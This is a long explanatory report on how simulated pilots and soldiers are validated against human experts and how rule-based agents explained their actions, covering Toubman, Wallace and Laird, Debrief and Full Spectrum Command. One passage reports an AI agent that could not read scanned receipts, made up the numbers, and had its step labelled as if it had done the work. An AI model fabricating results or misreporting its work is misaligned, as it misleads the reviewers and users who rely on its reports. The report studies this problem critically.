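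The rules do not make testing easier. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its online introduction, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively and that the necessary methods and tools are still emerging.

### Instructors rate machine-generated opponents

Experts can rate learned and hand-written agents in the same way if they judge only the behaviour they see. In *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) took this approach with opponents in long-range air combat, where pilots fight with radar and missiles. Dutch professionals had written four sets of behaviour for a team of four enemy fighters. Toubman generated four more by machine learning and tested whether instructors would rate the two kinds alike.

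The learning method, dynamic scripting, assigns weights to a collection of written rules instead of training a neural network, and raises the weights of rules used in victories. Toubman took the rules from the professionals' work and added variants, such as a 90-degree turn to the left where the original turned right. The enemy team then fought 40 simulated battles against one formation and 40 against another, and the program kept the highest-weighted variant of each rule.

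In early trials, fighters that used the method's ordinary scripts sometimes switched back and forth between attacking and defending when they were attacking one aircraft and another was attacking them. This could work quite well against other programs, but no pilot flies like that, and Toubman considered it unacceptable in training. The final version therefore produced finite-state machines, the format the professionals had used. In a finite-state machine, the fighter is always in one named state, such as attacking or defending, and follows only the rules for that state.

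F-16 pilots of the Royal Netherlands Air Force flew against all eight sets in a simulator, in teams of four, without knowing which set they were facing. Five other F-16 pilots, all qualified weapons instructors, then watched recordings and filled in a form with nine items. Toubman had wanted a description for every point on the scale, as Goerger and colleagues recommend, and tried to write them with four former instructor pilots, but they couldn't find events that would show objectively how well the enemy had done over a whole fight. Instead, the five weapons instructors rated how often something happened, from "never" (1) to "always" (5), and had to decide for themselves what counted. The final item was whether the enemy had tested the pilots' tactical skills.

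To compare the ratings, Toubman used an equivalence test, which avoids the mistake Campbell and Bolton warn about. It assumes that the two groups differ by at least some margin, and looks for evidence that they don't. In practice, one calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two averages. If the whole interval lies within the margin on either side of zero, the groups count as equivalent. These are three of the nine items:

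| What the enemy fighters did | Written | Generated | Margin | Interval for the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | 0.68 | −0.45 to 0.25 | equivalent |
| came close enough to affect the pilots' tactics | 3.18 | 3.92 | 1.00 | −1.25 to −0.23 | different |
| threatened the pilots as they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | 0.80 | −0.87 to −0.03 | undecided |

The first interval fits inside its margin. The second extends beyond −1.00, and an ordinary significance test confirmed a difference. The third extends slightly beyond −0.80, but the ordinary test found no significant difference either, so there were too few ratings to decide. Altogether, six items were equivalent, two differed and one was undecided. On both items that differed, the generated opponents did more of what the item described, which Toubman takes to mean that they were more challenging.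 Toubman concludes that the generated behaviour is valid for training "to a moderate extent".

This is about as much as the evidence supports. The margins for the six equivalent items ranged from 0.59 to 0.94 of a point, which is wide for a five-point scale. Toubman calculated them with a published formula that gives wider margins when ratings are more scattered, instead of asking instructors how large a difference would matter to a trainee. The instructors agreed only moderately (their intraclass correlation was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The written opponents were also a modest standard to meet, since their rating of 2.86 means they behaved intelligently slightly less often than "sometimes".

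Some comments revealed problems that didn't show up in the numbers. One instructor, who didn't know which opponents were generated, found several of their manoeuvres interesting for training but unrealistic, because they had no obvious tactical advantage. Others said they couldn't judge from the recordings whether the aircraft's flight was physically realistic, and the item on this received the fewest answers.

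The generated opponents still used readable rules that people had written or slightly altered, so the result doesn't show that a neural network would do as well. But the instructors never saw the rules, so the same procedure would work on a network, and Toubman suggests using it for one.

### Pilots predict what an agent will do

An expert can also say in advance how an agent ought to behave. Kuroswiski, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond visual range air combat simulations*, involved fighter pilots in the face validation of human-designed agents for long-range combat. The agents had more than 100 adjustable settings. The pilots picked the three they thought would matter most: how close to get before firing, how much danger to accept before starting an ordinary defence, and how much to accept before starting a last-ditch one. The researchers made seven agents with different values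 for these settings, from reckless to very cautious. The pilots then predicted whether each agent would be high, medium or low on qualities such as aggressiveness and lethality.

On average, the agents' behaviour in the simulation matched the pilots' predictions by 86 percent on the researchers' measure. The worst match, 63 percent, was for an agent that was more aggressive and lethal than the pilots expected. A mismatch could mean a fault in the agent or a mistake by the pilots, so the researchers treated it as a reason to replay and examine the fights. Predicting behaviour beforehand is a stricter test than just watching it, because it's easy to find a reason for almost any manoeuvre after seeing it.

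Before any of this, the researchers had run a check that needed no expert. They set two identical aircraft with identical agents against each other, expecting each side to win equally often. In the northern hemisphere, one side won 41 percent of the fights and the other 34. In the southern hemisphere, the advantage reversed. The cause was a fault in the simulated F-16, which started left turns more quickly than right ones, and the imbalance disappeared when they switched to another aircraft model. They also found fights decided by a heading difference of less than one degree, so they added small random errors to the agents' decisions, because no pilot is that precise.

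In later runs where both sides behaved alike, the side with the shorter-range missile won at most 10 percent of the fights. In one pairing where that side flew more cautiously, it won 23 percent. An analyst who used the agents to decide whether the longer-range missile was worth buying would therefore be measuring the agents' tactics as well as the missile. The analyst might reach the wrong conclusion even if instructors had approved the agents as sparring partners and every manoeuvre looked realistic.

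### What changes when the agent has learned

For a learned agent, face validation may be the main evidence available. Goerger noted in 2003 that it was very difficult to do more than a face evaluation of even the simplest behaviour stored in a neural network. With other kinds of agent, an expert could sometimes examine the agent's knowledge and how it had chosen its action, which Goerger thought would give a better idea of how the agent would behave in untested situations. If a rule-based pilot breaks off an attack at the right moment, and the rule responsible refers to fuel, the expert can expect it to break off in other fights when fuel is low. If a network does the same, the expert can't tell whether it responded to the fuel, the distance from base or the time since take-off, which may all have changed together in the scenarios shown.

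Watching more scenarios helps experts rule out rare faults, but only slowly. If an agent fires without authorisation in 5 percent of fights, experts who watch 60 randomly chosen fights have about a 5 percent chance (0.95<sup>60</sup>) of seeing no violation. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, they would have to watch about 3,000 fights without seeing a violation. A computer can run that many and count unauthorised shots, but no panel of instructors can watch them all to judge whether the tactics are sensible. Results from 3,000 fights also apply only to the kind of situation those fights came from. The same arithmetic applies to a rule-based agent, but its reviewers can also search the rules for the fault.

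Retraining an agent produces no list of edited rules, so the experts in effect have a new agent to judge. Toubman's comparison took three days of simulator sessions with 17 pilots, plus the time of five instructors, and a team that retrains its agent every week could not repeat that each time. The 1998 National Research Council panel suggested a less demanding check for new versions of written models, in which a review board would compare them with the old versions to make sure they still produced the same correct behaviour. For a learned agent, the developers could save the scenarios that experts had approved, run the new version through them, and send the experts only the fights in which it acted differently. Programs can do much of that sorting. But this only checks behaviour that the scenarios bring out, and retraining may have changed something else.

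Finally, a learned agent may have adapted to faults in the simulator. If developers had used reinforcement learning to train a fighter in the simulator with the faulty F-16, it would probably have learned to start its turns to the left, because that won fights. This habit would be useless or harmful in a corrected simulator or a real aircraft, but an expert who saw it would have had no reason to object, since real pilots often turn left. Running each scenario again as a mirror image would expose this particular habit, but the developers would first have to suspect that left and right might differ. The validation team therefore needs someone who knows where the simulator is wrong, as well as experts who know how pilots fight.

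## Can an agent be compared with an expert automatically?

Watching an agent's test runs takes both an expert who can recognise wrong behaviour and a developer who can find its cause. They spend much of their time finding nothing because, as Wallace points out, developers have usually corrected the worst faults by this stage and the remaining ones appear in only a few runs. In 2003 Wallace and John Laird, one of Soar's creators, published a method in which a program compares the agent's behaviour with an expert's and people look only at the differences.

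### Behaviour traces and edit distance

It isn't enough to check that the agent and the expert reach the same result. A simulated wingman that shoots down the enemy without asking for clearance gets the right result, but trainees who fly with it will learn the wrong procedure. The program therefore compares behaviour traces. A behaviour trace is a time-ordered record in which every entry gives the situation, the actor's current goals and the action. Part of a simulated pilot's trace might look like this:

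| Situation | Goals, from broad to narrow | Action |
|---|---|---|
| no contacts on radar | fly the mission, patrol | hold heading |
| enemy on radar | fly the mission, intercept, get clearance | call the command centre |
| clearance received, enemy in range | fly the mission, intercept, employ weapons | fire |

A software agent can write its goals to a file as it runs, but a human expert has to state them, either aloud during the task or immediately afterwards. The trace records these goals without the reasoning behind them, because the comparison program needs records that both experts and agents can supply.

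The simplest way to compare two traces is by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the expert patrols, calls the command centre, attacks and returns to base. An agent that skips the call is one insertion away from the expert, and an agent that calls its wingman instead is one replacement away. The program compares each of the agent's traces with the most similar expert trace and reports every edit as a possible error.

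This works badly when there are many right ways to do a task. If a task has two parts and the expert has four ways of doing each, there are 16 correct sequences, and the program may report false errors until the expert has demonstrated them all. The problem is much worse for longer tasks. In the simpler of Wallace's two test worlds, the agent had 32 goals and actions, which could form about 10<sup>30</sup> sequences of 20 steps. Most of these make no sense, but edit distance cannot account for rules such as having to unlock a door before opening it.

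### Building a tree from the traces

Wallace and Laird's alternative, behaviour bounding, summarises all the expert's traces in one tree, with the overall goal at the top, its subgoals below and the actions at the bottom. In an example adapted from Wallace's, an expert pursues the goal "reach the waypoint" by setting the altitude to 30,000 feet, computing the heading and setting the heading.

1. From this trace, the program builds the strictest possible tree. It requires all three steps in that order and an altitude of exactly 30,000 feet.
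2. In another trace, the expert computes the heading before setting the altitude, this time to 20,000 feet. The program drops the required order for those two steps and accepts any altitude between 20,000 and 30,000 feet.
3. In a third trace, the aircraft is already at the right altitude, and the expert only sets the heading. The program now marks "reach the waypoint" as a goal that does not always need all its steps.
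4. The program builds a tree from the agent's traces in the same way and reports where it differs from the expert's.

If the agent's tree is at least as strict as the expert's in every respect, the agent's behaviour is probably correct. If the agent's tree has a step under a goal where the expert never used it, such as firing a missile while returning to base, the program treats this as a definite error. If the agent uses the right steps but breaks a requirement, for example by flying to the waypoint at 15,000 feet, this is probably an error, though the expert may not have demonstrated that altitude.

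The division into goals alone rules out many orders of actions. Sixteen different actions can occur in about 21 trillion orders. If they belong to a tree in which every goal splits in two, and the agent finishes each goal before starting the next, only 32,768 of those orders are possible. The tree also reduces the number of demonstrations needed. For the task with two parts and four ways of doing each, four traces can be enough instead of 16, provided every way appears in at least one.

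Wallace also derives how many traces, *m*, are enough to learn a tree with *N* goals and actions, if the tree is to have an error rate of at most *ε* with probability 1 − *δ*:

*m* ≥ (1/*ε*) × [(*N*² + *N*) ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)]

The number grows roughly with the square of *N*, far more slowly than the number of possible sequences does. But for 32 goals and actions, an error rate of 10 percent and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 7,350 traces, more than any expert will fly. This is a worst case, since the formula allows for a required order between any two goals or actions, while the tree only orders steps under the same goal. The formula shows that the method should scale, but it does little to help a developer decide how many flights to record.

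### What the tree loses

The tree has only one entry for each step under a goal, so it cannot record that the expert repeated a step. Wallace describes a case where an expert sometimes does A, B, A and sometimes A, B, but never B, A. Suppose the goal is to attack, A is checking the radar and B is firing. In the longer sequence the expert checks the radar both before and after firing, so the program drops any required order between the two. The tree then accepts an agent that fires first and checks the radar afterwards. Edit distance catches this mistake easily if it compares the sequences of goals.

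The mark on "reach the waypoint" also loses information, because it shows that some steps are optional but not which ones. An agent that sometimes computes a heading and never turns to it would therefore match the tree. Wallace suggests marking each step as "always" or "sometimes" instead. This would also solve the A, B, A problem, but only if the developers split the goal into two invented subgoals, one for "A, B" and an optional one for the final A.

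### How well it found errors

To test the method, Wallace used a Soar agent in place of the human expert and made flawed copies of it by changing its knowledge at random. Wallace could then compare the agents' knowledge directly and list each copy's errors by hand. Using an agent as the expert also avoided the hardest part of applying the method in practice, which is that a human expert has to name goals consistently and in the same terms as the agent. If the expert says "closing in" where the agent's file says "achieve proximity", the program will report a difference that isn't there.

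The results are measured by sensitivity and report density. Sensitivity is the share of the agent's actual errors that the report reveals. Report density is the number of errors revealed divided by the number of differences in the report. If an agent makes ten errors, and a report listing 20 differences reveals six of them, sensitivity is 0.6 and density is 0.3. Density can exceed 1 because one reported difference may account for several errors. For example, an agent that contacts the control tower after starting to land, instead of before, has made three errors by leaving out a call, adding one and putting the two steps in the wrong order.

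The first test world was a grid in which the agent had to find and fetch an object. Seven families of experiments each compared the expert with one flawed copy on different sets of traces. Behaviour bounding was at least as sensitive as edit distance in six of them, whether edit distance compared actions or goals. It did worse in the seventh, where the expert's behaviour followed the A, B, A pattern.

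The second world was an urban-combat simulation built on the commercial game Unreal, with an agent developed independently of this research. Its traces contained up to 200 goals and actions, compared with 20 to 30 in the grid world. In two of the six families, behaviour bounding found none of the errors (a sensitivity of zero) because the expert's tree had become too permissive. Edit distance scored zero more often. Where behaviour bounding found errors, its average density was 0.18, so a developer had to look at five or six differences for each error.

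Many of the false alarms came from actions that the agent could take in response to events, whatever its current goal. Soar cannot pursue two separate goals at once, so these actions appeared in the trace under whichever goal was active. Leaving them out raised the average density to 0.35. But developers could then no longer use the report to find faults in those actions, and a combat agent's responses to sudden events are surely among the things they most need to check.

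Wallace then tested whether the reports saved time. Five members of the Soar research group each looked for two faults, an added rule and a missing rule, in a 78-rule agent from the grid world. They used the report for one fault and their usual tools for the other. They found faults faster with the report (*p* = .0006) and so finished the repair sooner (*p* = .0002), but editing the rules took about as long either way. With only five people, such low *p*-values mean that the time saving was very consistent across them. Wallace describes the saving as significant but gives no average. The faults were also ones that Wallace expected the method to reveal well, and the agent had only a small fraction of TacAir-Soar's 5,200 rules.

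### Finding goals for a learned policy

Behaviour bounding doesn't use the agent's rules, so it can in principle check a neural network. Wallace suggested using it to check learned systems, which military users often distrusted. The method assumes that the agent isn't learning, which is true of a network with frozen weights. After retraining, the developers would need new traces from the agent, which a simulator can produce overnight, but they could keep the expert's tree. This is a considerable advantage over face validation, where the experts have to watch the agent again.

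Goals are a bigger problem. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes neural networks as models in which the reasons for actions are implicit. A network that sets the stick and throttle ten times a second leaves a trace of thousands of control settings under the single goal "fly the mission". A tree built from this trace would have no subgoals to rule anything out, so after a few flights it would probably accept almost any stick position in any order.

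Developers can avoid this by designing the policy to choose goals. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in a game where two players herd cattle into a pen. The networks chose only which animal to pursue, and hand-written equations controlled their movement, so every decision was a choice of target. Each of 62 students played with one of three artificial partners, and the researchers compared the decisions and paths with those of human pairs. The partner that followed a hand-written rule behaved most like a person, as expected, since the researchers had derived the rule from human players. A network trained with copies of itself behaved least like a person. A network with the same design and reward, but trained with the hand-written partner, fell in between.

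A behaviour tree can supply some goals too. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) replaced only the engagement branch of a simulated fighter's behaviour tree with a learned policy. The other branches, such as patrol and return to base, stayed hand-written. A trace could name those branches as goals, but everything the network did in a fight would be labelled "engage". The researchers had fighter pilots watch recordings of the policy rather than comparing it with human flights. The pilots recognised tactics from their own training, such as mutual support.

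A language model can also label the goals afterwards. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people and AI agents doing the same 16 office tasks. A program split each recording into segments, and a language model named each segment's subgoal and arranged the subgoals in a hierarchy. When the researchers matched the human and AI hierarchies, 83.0 percent of the steps corresponded, and 99.8 percent of the matched steps were in the same order. The method is quite close to Wallace and Laird's, except that nobody had to state any goals.

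But the labels a language model gives to an agent's steps can hide the errors a reviewer is looking for. In one task, an agent could not read scanned receipts and made up the numbers. The language model labelled the step as extracting data from the receipts, because it had repeated the user's instruction. A comparison based on these labels would have shown no difference between this agent and a worker who had read the receipts. The military equivalent would be a step labelled "identify the target" when the agent had been told to identify the target but had not done so.

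Other work also suggests that goals are hard to label. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label edits that people and AI agents made in machine-learning competitions. The labels for an edit's purpose agreed least with an independent annotator's labels. Labels for human recordings may be easier to check. *AceAction-5M* (2026) describes a system that labels subgoals in recordings of people playing 3D games and keeps only the samples that two further models approve. A similar system might spare a pilot from announcing every goal.

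Inferring an agent's goal from its path alone is still unreliable. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best method tested identified the goal in about 36 percent of cases after seeing half the path, and in about 56 percent after seeing all of it. A method that is right 56 percent of the time would identify all the goals in a ten-goal trace only about three times in a thousand, if its mistakes were independent.

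Researchers can also look for goals inside the network by training a small model, called a probe, to predict the goal from the network's internal values. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that such probes reached about 50 percent accuracy for subgoals that weren't labelled in the network's training data. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find which squares an agent planned to visit in the puzzle game Sokoban. A planned route is more informative than a list of moves, but researchers still can't tell from it what the agent is trying to achieve.

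### Comparing learned agents without goals

Most recent comparisons of learned agents with people ignore goals. One common measure, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses parts of two recordings to align them as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. If a pilot makes a turn in three seconds and an agent makes the same turn in five, they score as nearly identical.

*Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to a simulated robot hand that opened doors, hammered nails, twirled a pen and moved a ball. People could easily tell ordinary reward-trained agents from human demonstrators. Agents limited to short sequences of actions learned from human demonstrations scored closer to human movement, and people found them hard to tell apart from humans.

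The measure is useful for ranking agents but much less useful for finding faults, because it produces a distance without identifying which step was wrong. Guo and colleagues also average the distance over every pairing of a human recording with an agent recording. If half the experts break left and half break right, an agent that perfectly copies those who break left still gets a worse score because it differs from the rest. Wallace's edit-distance program avoided this by comparing the agent with only the most similar expert trace.

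Stricter measures can exaggerate differences. *Stack more levels* (2026) compared reward-trained agents with 95 recordings of people playing a Mario game and found almost no exact agreement between their actions. But an agent that jumps a moment later than the person counts as wrong by this measure, even if it clears the same gap.

A high score can also be misleading. Besides the learned engagement policy, Dantas and colleagues trained networks to imitate a Brazilian Air Force pilot who had flown the same diving attack 30 times in an F-16 simulator. On recordings held back for testing, the best network accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the pilot's control inputs. But those recordings contained only situations the pilot had flown into, so the score doesn't show how well the network would perform as its own errors accumulated.

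Some comparisons measure broader habits. Yan and colleagues counted how often the competitors changed their basic approach, for example by switching to a different kind of model. People did so in 25 percent of their edits, one AI agent in 9 percent and the other in 58 percent. A similar count for simulated pilots, such as how often they switch targets, would not require goals or matching flights. It could help experts find an agent that switches unusually often, but they would still have to work out whether this was a fault.

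Comparison is simpler when a language model plays a commander, because the model chooses from a list of actions in plain words. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had language models and human experts play the same two-move war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and the differences depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers told them to simulate a discussion among the players or just give the team's decision. A model that matched the experts under one set of instructions would therefore need another comparison if the instructions changed.

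## How did rule-based agents explain their actions?

Comparing an agent with an expert can show that the agent attacked too early, but not why. A developer could look for the cause in the agent's rules, but a pilot or an infantry officer usually couldn't. So from the early 1990s, several groups built programs that let users question a simulated pilot or soldier after a mission. They borrowed the idea from medical expert systems, which at first explained their advice by displaying the rules behind it.

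### MYCIN and the replay of rules

MYCIN was an expert system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to identify the bacteria causing an infection and recommend antibiotics. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, its explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on as code in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that the same rule in English would partly explain to a doctor why the program was asking a question. Translation was fairly easy because all the rules were built from a library of 60 basic components, each with an English template.

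*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a typical consultation. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types "WHY". The program displays the rule it is trying to apply and the three facts it has already established about the organism, including that it is rod-shaped. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the program will conclude that the organism probably belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second "WHY" displays the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor can also type "HOW" to find out where a fact came from. The answer may be another rule, or "You said so" with the number of the question the doctor answered.

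Doctors wanted consultation programs to explain their decisions. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 statements about what such a program should do, on a scale from −2 to 2. Explaining its decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45. More than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, but the researchers found no clear differences in ratings between groups of physicians.

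MYCIN's explanations were much less useful for teaching. William Clancey built a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and found that the rules did not include the reasons behind them. For example, one rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug is deposited in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could display the rule but not this reason, because the program did not contain it.

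A trace could also suggest reasons that did not exist. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. So it might ask whether a patient was an alcoholic before asking about steroids only because the rule about alcoholism had a lower number, while a student would naturally look for a medical reason.

Rule traces worked even less well for a simulated pilot than for MYCIN. MYCIN stopped to ask questions, and each question came from one rule that a doctor could read. In a typical TacAir-Soar mission, rules fired more than 6,000 times, and many of these firings only maintained the program's internal records. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) concludes from earlier work on expert systems that explanations based on rule traces tend to fail because they contain too much implementation detail and too little about the subject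 or the reasons for the design.

### Debrief's experiments on its own agent

Lewis Johnson, at the University of Southern California, built Debrief as an addition to TacAir-Soar. Debrief repeated a decision with facts removed to work out which ones had mattered, instead of displaying rules.

In Johnson's example, a simulated fighter is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. A friendly radar plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the fighter closes in and shoots it down. Afterwards, the user asks for a summary of the mission, selects the sentence "I started using my weapons", and asks for an explanation. Debrief then works as follows:

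1. **Recall the situation.** During the mission, Debrief stored each decision that the developers had marked as worth explaining, together with everything in working memory that had changed since the previous one. It uses these records to rebuild the situation at the moment of the decision.
2. **Replay the decision.** It runs TacAir-Soar's own rules on a copy of that situation, disconnected from the simulated aircraft, and checks that they choose "employ weapons" again.
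3. **Remove one attribute.** It deletes a single fact from the copy and runs the rules again.
4. **Keep the attribute if the choice changes.** If the rules now choose a different action, the deleted fact goes into the explanation. If the deleted item has attributes of its own, as the enemy aircraft does, Debrief tests each of those in the same way.

The second step can fail because Debrief records the situation only after the agent has chosen its action, and by then the action may have changed something. When this step fails, Debrief looks for a combination of the recorded situation and the one just before it in which the rules make the original choice.

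A simplified version of the test might look like this:

| Fact removed | Choice on replay | In the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| none | employ weapons | (check only) |
| the fighter's position on its patrol route | employ weapons | no |
| the enemy is known to be hostile | something else | yes |
| the rules of engagement are satisfied | something else | yes |
| the fighter has chosen a path for the interception | something else | yes |

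In the real case, Debrief simulated seven variants, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it did. It needed so few, despite the many facts in the agent's working memory, because the first replay created a new rule by chunking. When Debrief then deleted a fact that the choice had not depended on, this rule still matched and gave the answer immediately. Debrief had to run another simulation only when it deleted a relevant fact. It could also use such rules later to explain similar decisions.

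The explanation also mentioned that the fighter might have flown towards the enemy to reduce the distance if circumstances had been slightly different. The user could then ask about the facts in the explanation. When asked why the agent believed the rules of engagement were satisfied, Debrief listed three facts: the aircraft was known to be hostile, the fighter had identified it electronically, and the radar plane had confirmed the identification. Such an answer could help an expert find faults like the shortcut that made TacAir-Soar's pilots identify enemies too quickly, because it shows what evidence the agent accepted.

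### What Debrief needed and what it could miss

Debrief did not read the agent's rules. Soar doesn't allow an agent to inspect its own rules, a deliberate restriction that reflects how little people can observe of their own memory processes. Debrief found the important facts entirely by changing the situation and observing the choice, so the method does not in principle require rules. (Researchers have since tried similar experiments on neural networks by altering their inputs.)

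Debrief needed a decision process that it could rerun without affecting the simulated world, and a situation made up of named parts. TacAir-Soar's working memory had an entry for whether the enemy was known to be hostile, so Debrief could delete that entry, rerun the decision and put the result into a sentence. The developers had to describe which attributes in working memory were relevant to explanations and how their values could change, and to mark the operators that represented decisions. They did not have to describe how the agent used this information, because Debrief determined that itself.

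Debrief could miss that a decision depended on something being absent. If a fighter fires because no friendly aircraft is near the target, Debrief has no entry to delete, and chunking cannot always trace the choice back to the absence. Developers can get around this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown" or "none", which Debrief can remove like any other. But they have to foresee which absences will matter, so Debrief may still miss a dependence that nobody anticipated, which a reviewer would surely want to know about.

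Testing facts one at a time can also miss facts that duplicate each other. If the agent has both an electronic identification and a report from the radar plane, and either would be enough for it to fire, removing just one doesn't change its choice. The explanation would then omit both, although the agent needed at least one of them to fire. Testing pairs would solve this, but with 100 facts there are 4,950 pairs to test.

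Some of the altered situations also made little sense. After Debrief deleted a fact, the agent's rules often restored it or reached a state where they could not continue. Debrief had to detect both cases, because otherwise it might have treated a side effect of the experiment as a change in the agent's decision.

Even a perfect result would not have resolved one of Johnson's complaints about rule traces. Debrief could show that the agent would not have used its weapons before choosing an interception path, but it could not explain why a pilot should choose the path first. As with the tetracycline rule, the reason was known to the experts or recorded in the developers' notes.

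By 1994, Debrief could describe or explain 66 types of event in fights between one fighter and one or two opponents. It had more than 1,700 rules, about as many as TacAir-Soar had in 1995. Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried it during development. Johnson reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for validating the agent and building confidence in it, and that the clumsy English did not bother the pilots much. The pilots often wanted to question the statements in an explanation, so Johnson added explanations of beliefs.

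This is good evidence that pilots wanted such a tool and could use it. But Johnson reports no controlled comparison, such as one between pilots who had the explanations and pilots who only watched the fights. Greater confidence is also ambiguous, because a clear explanation might make people trust a faulty agent more. A better test would have been to plant errors in the agent and count how many the pilots found.

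Debrief also had practical drawbacks. SoarTech, which later developed a different explanation system for TacAir-Soar, considered Debrief too closely tied to the agent and reported that it had slowed the agent down. Debrief relied on chunking, which TacAir-Soar's developers eventually switched off.

### Full Spectrum Command

In the Army training game Full Spectrum Command, the player is a captain in charge of about 120 simulated soldiers. The player gives orders to platoons, and the program breaks each order into smaller tasks. An order to clear a building, for example, becomes one task for the squad that secures the perimeter and another for the squads that go in. The program then divides the second task by floor and room. With so many steps between an order and a soldier's movements, players might feel that their orders had no effect, or blame the program for their own mistakes.

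Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe how they added explanations to the after-action review, the discussion after an exercise of what happened and why. They called the feature "Explainable AI". Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, credit them with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence", which researchers now use for systems of all kinds. (Van Lent was also one of the authors of the later paper.)

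The first system to carry the name was modest. While the game ran, it logged every shot, every new or changed unit, and every new or changed task. A mission of between half an hour and two hours produced thousands or tens of thousands of entries. Afterwards, the program marked nine kinds of event on a timeline, such as a soldier's death or a platoon's first contact with the enemy. The player could replay the mission, stop at any point, click on a soldier, and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon:

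- What is its mission?
- What is the status of the mission?
- How is the platoon organised for the task?
- How many soldiers does it have?
- How much ammunition is left?

The program filled in a sentence template from the log. Its answer to the first question might be that the mission was to clear a building in two steps, securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. Because players chose from a fixed menu, the program could answer every question they could ask, but none of the five was a "why" question. Unlike Debrief, the program did not replay decisions under altered conditions, so it could report what a platoon was doing but not test what had caused it.

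Van Lent and colleagues acknowledge that their program could not explain why a platoon has to secure the perimeter before assaulting the building, because the task description contained the order of the steps but not the reason for it. They considered adding a reason to each task by hand, but thought this too cumbersome because someone would have to do it again whenever a task changed. Instead, they proposed as future work that a planning program work out the steps from basic principles of tactics. The same reasoning would then produce both the behaviour and the explanation, so the two would be sure to match.

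An early version of the game also explained what squads and smaller teams were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep the player's attention on the platoons and partly because players could see from them that some behaviour did not match Army doctrine. Some of it departed from doctrine because the experts could not agree on how to interpret the doctrine, and some because the developers ran short of time. According to van Lent and colleagues, people could not see these departures by watching the soldiers.

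The explanations had therefore exposed faults that face validation would probably have missed. Removing the explanations is understandable in a training game, since a captain who read them might have learned the wrong procedure. But it also took away one way for instructors and captains to find the faults in the version they used, and they had the most reason to care whether the soldiers followed doctrine. Anyone who relies on an agent's explanations should ask who decides which ones users see.

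The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003. Of the soldiers who used it, 88 percent considered its realism adequate or excellent, and 60 percent thought it had high training value. The institute did not design the evaluation to test the explanations and did not mention them in its results.

### Why hand-written soldiers could not answer "why"

Van Lent and others at the University of Southern California then tried to build an explanation system that would work with more than one simulation. They connected it to Full Spectrum Command and to the OneSAF Objective System, another tactical simulation. In *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues list 18 questions that the system could answer for at least one of the two simulations, or could have answered with better logs, and again none begins with "why".

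People had written all the behaviour in both simulations, but much of it was in a form that the explanation system could not use. When a OneSAF team cleared a room, for instance, one soldier first threw in a grenade to suppress enemy fire. The program stored the throw and the entry as a fixed sequence, without the grenade's purpose, so the system could not explain the throw or suggest another way to achieve the same purpose. Ordinary Java code determined which soldiers went in first, and the explanation system could not interpret that code.

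The logs also caused problems. In one case, Full Spectrum Command created a task and updated it four times within two thousandths of a second. The program was only filling in the task's details, but a literal explanation would have described the soldier as changing its mind four times. The OneSAF log left out so much about the larger tasks that the researchers had to watch a run and enter some of the information by hand.

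Such gaps can produce strange answers. In a sample dialogue from Lane, Core and colleagues' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, the user questions an enemy soldier about one point in the battle. The soldier says it is withdrawing, then, when asked about its health, says it has been killed. Presumably the records did not show that the soldier's task ended when it died. A user can easily spot a contradiction like this, but would have no way of noticing a false answer that sounded plausible.

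Gomboc and colleagues concluded that developers have to plan for explanation from the beginning, because adding it later means extensive changes to the simulation. They recommended storing an agent's goals, the conditions for each action and its expected effects in a form that other programs could read. Some researchers later built support for explanation into the tools for making agents. *Designs for explaining intelligent agents* (2009), for example, offers reusable designs for explanations, with examples in Herbal, a language for writing cognitive models.

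Most simulations already existed, however, so Core and colleagues described three ways to connect an explanation system to an existing one. If the agent plans its actions, and its goals, conditions and effects are already explicit, a program can import them automatically. Rules need some manual work, because not every condition in a rule is a reason for the action. A rule for firing a rifle might require ammunition, forbid firing when a friend is in the way, and check an internal marker that stops the rule from acting twice. Someone has to label these conditions before the program can explain the shot sensibly. If the behaviour is written in ordinary program code, someone has to write a separate description of all of it.

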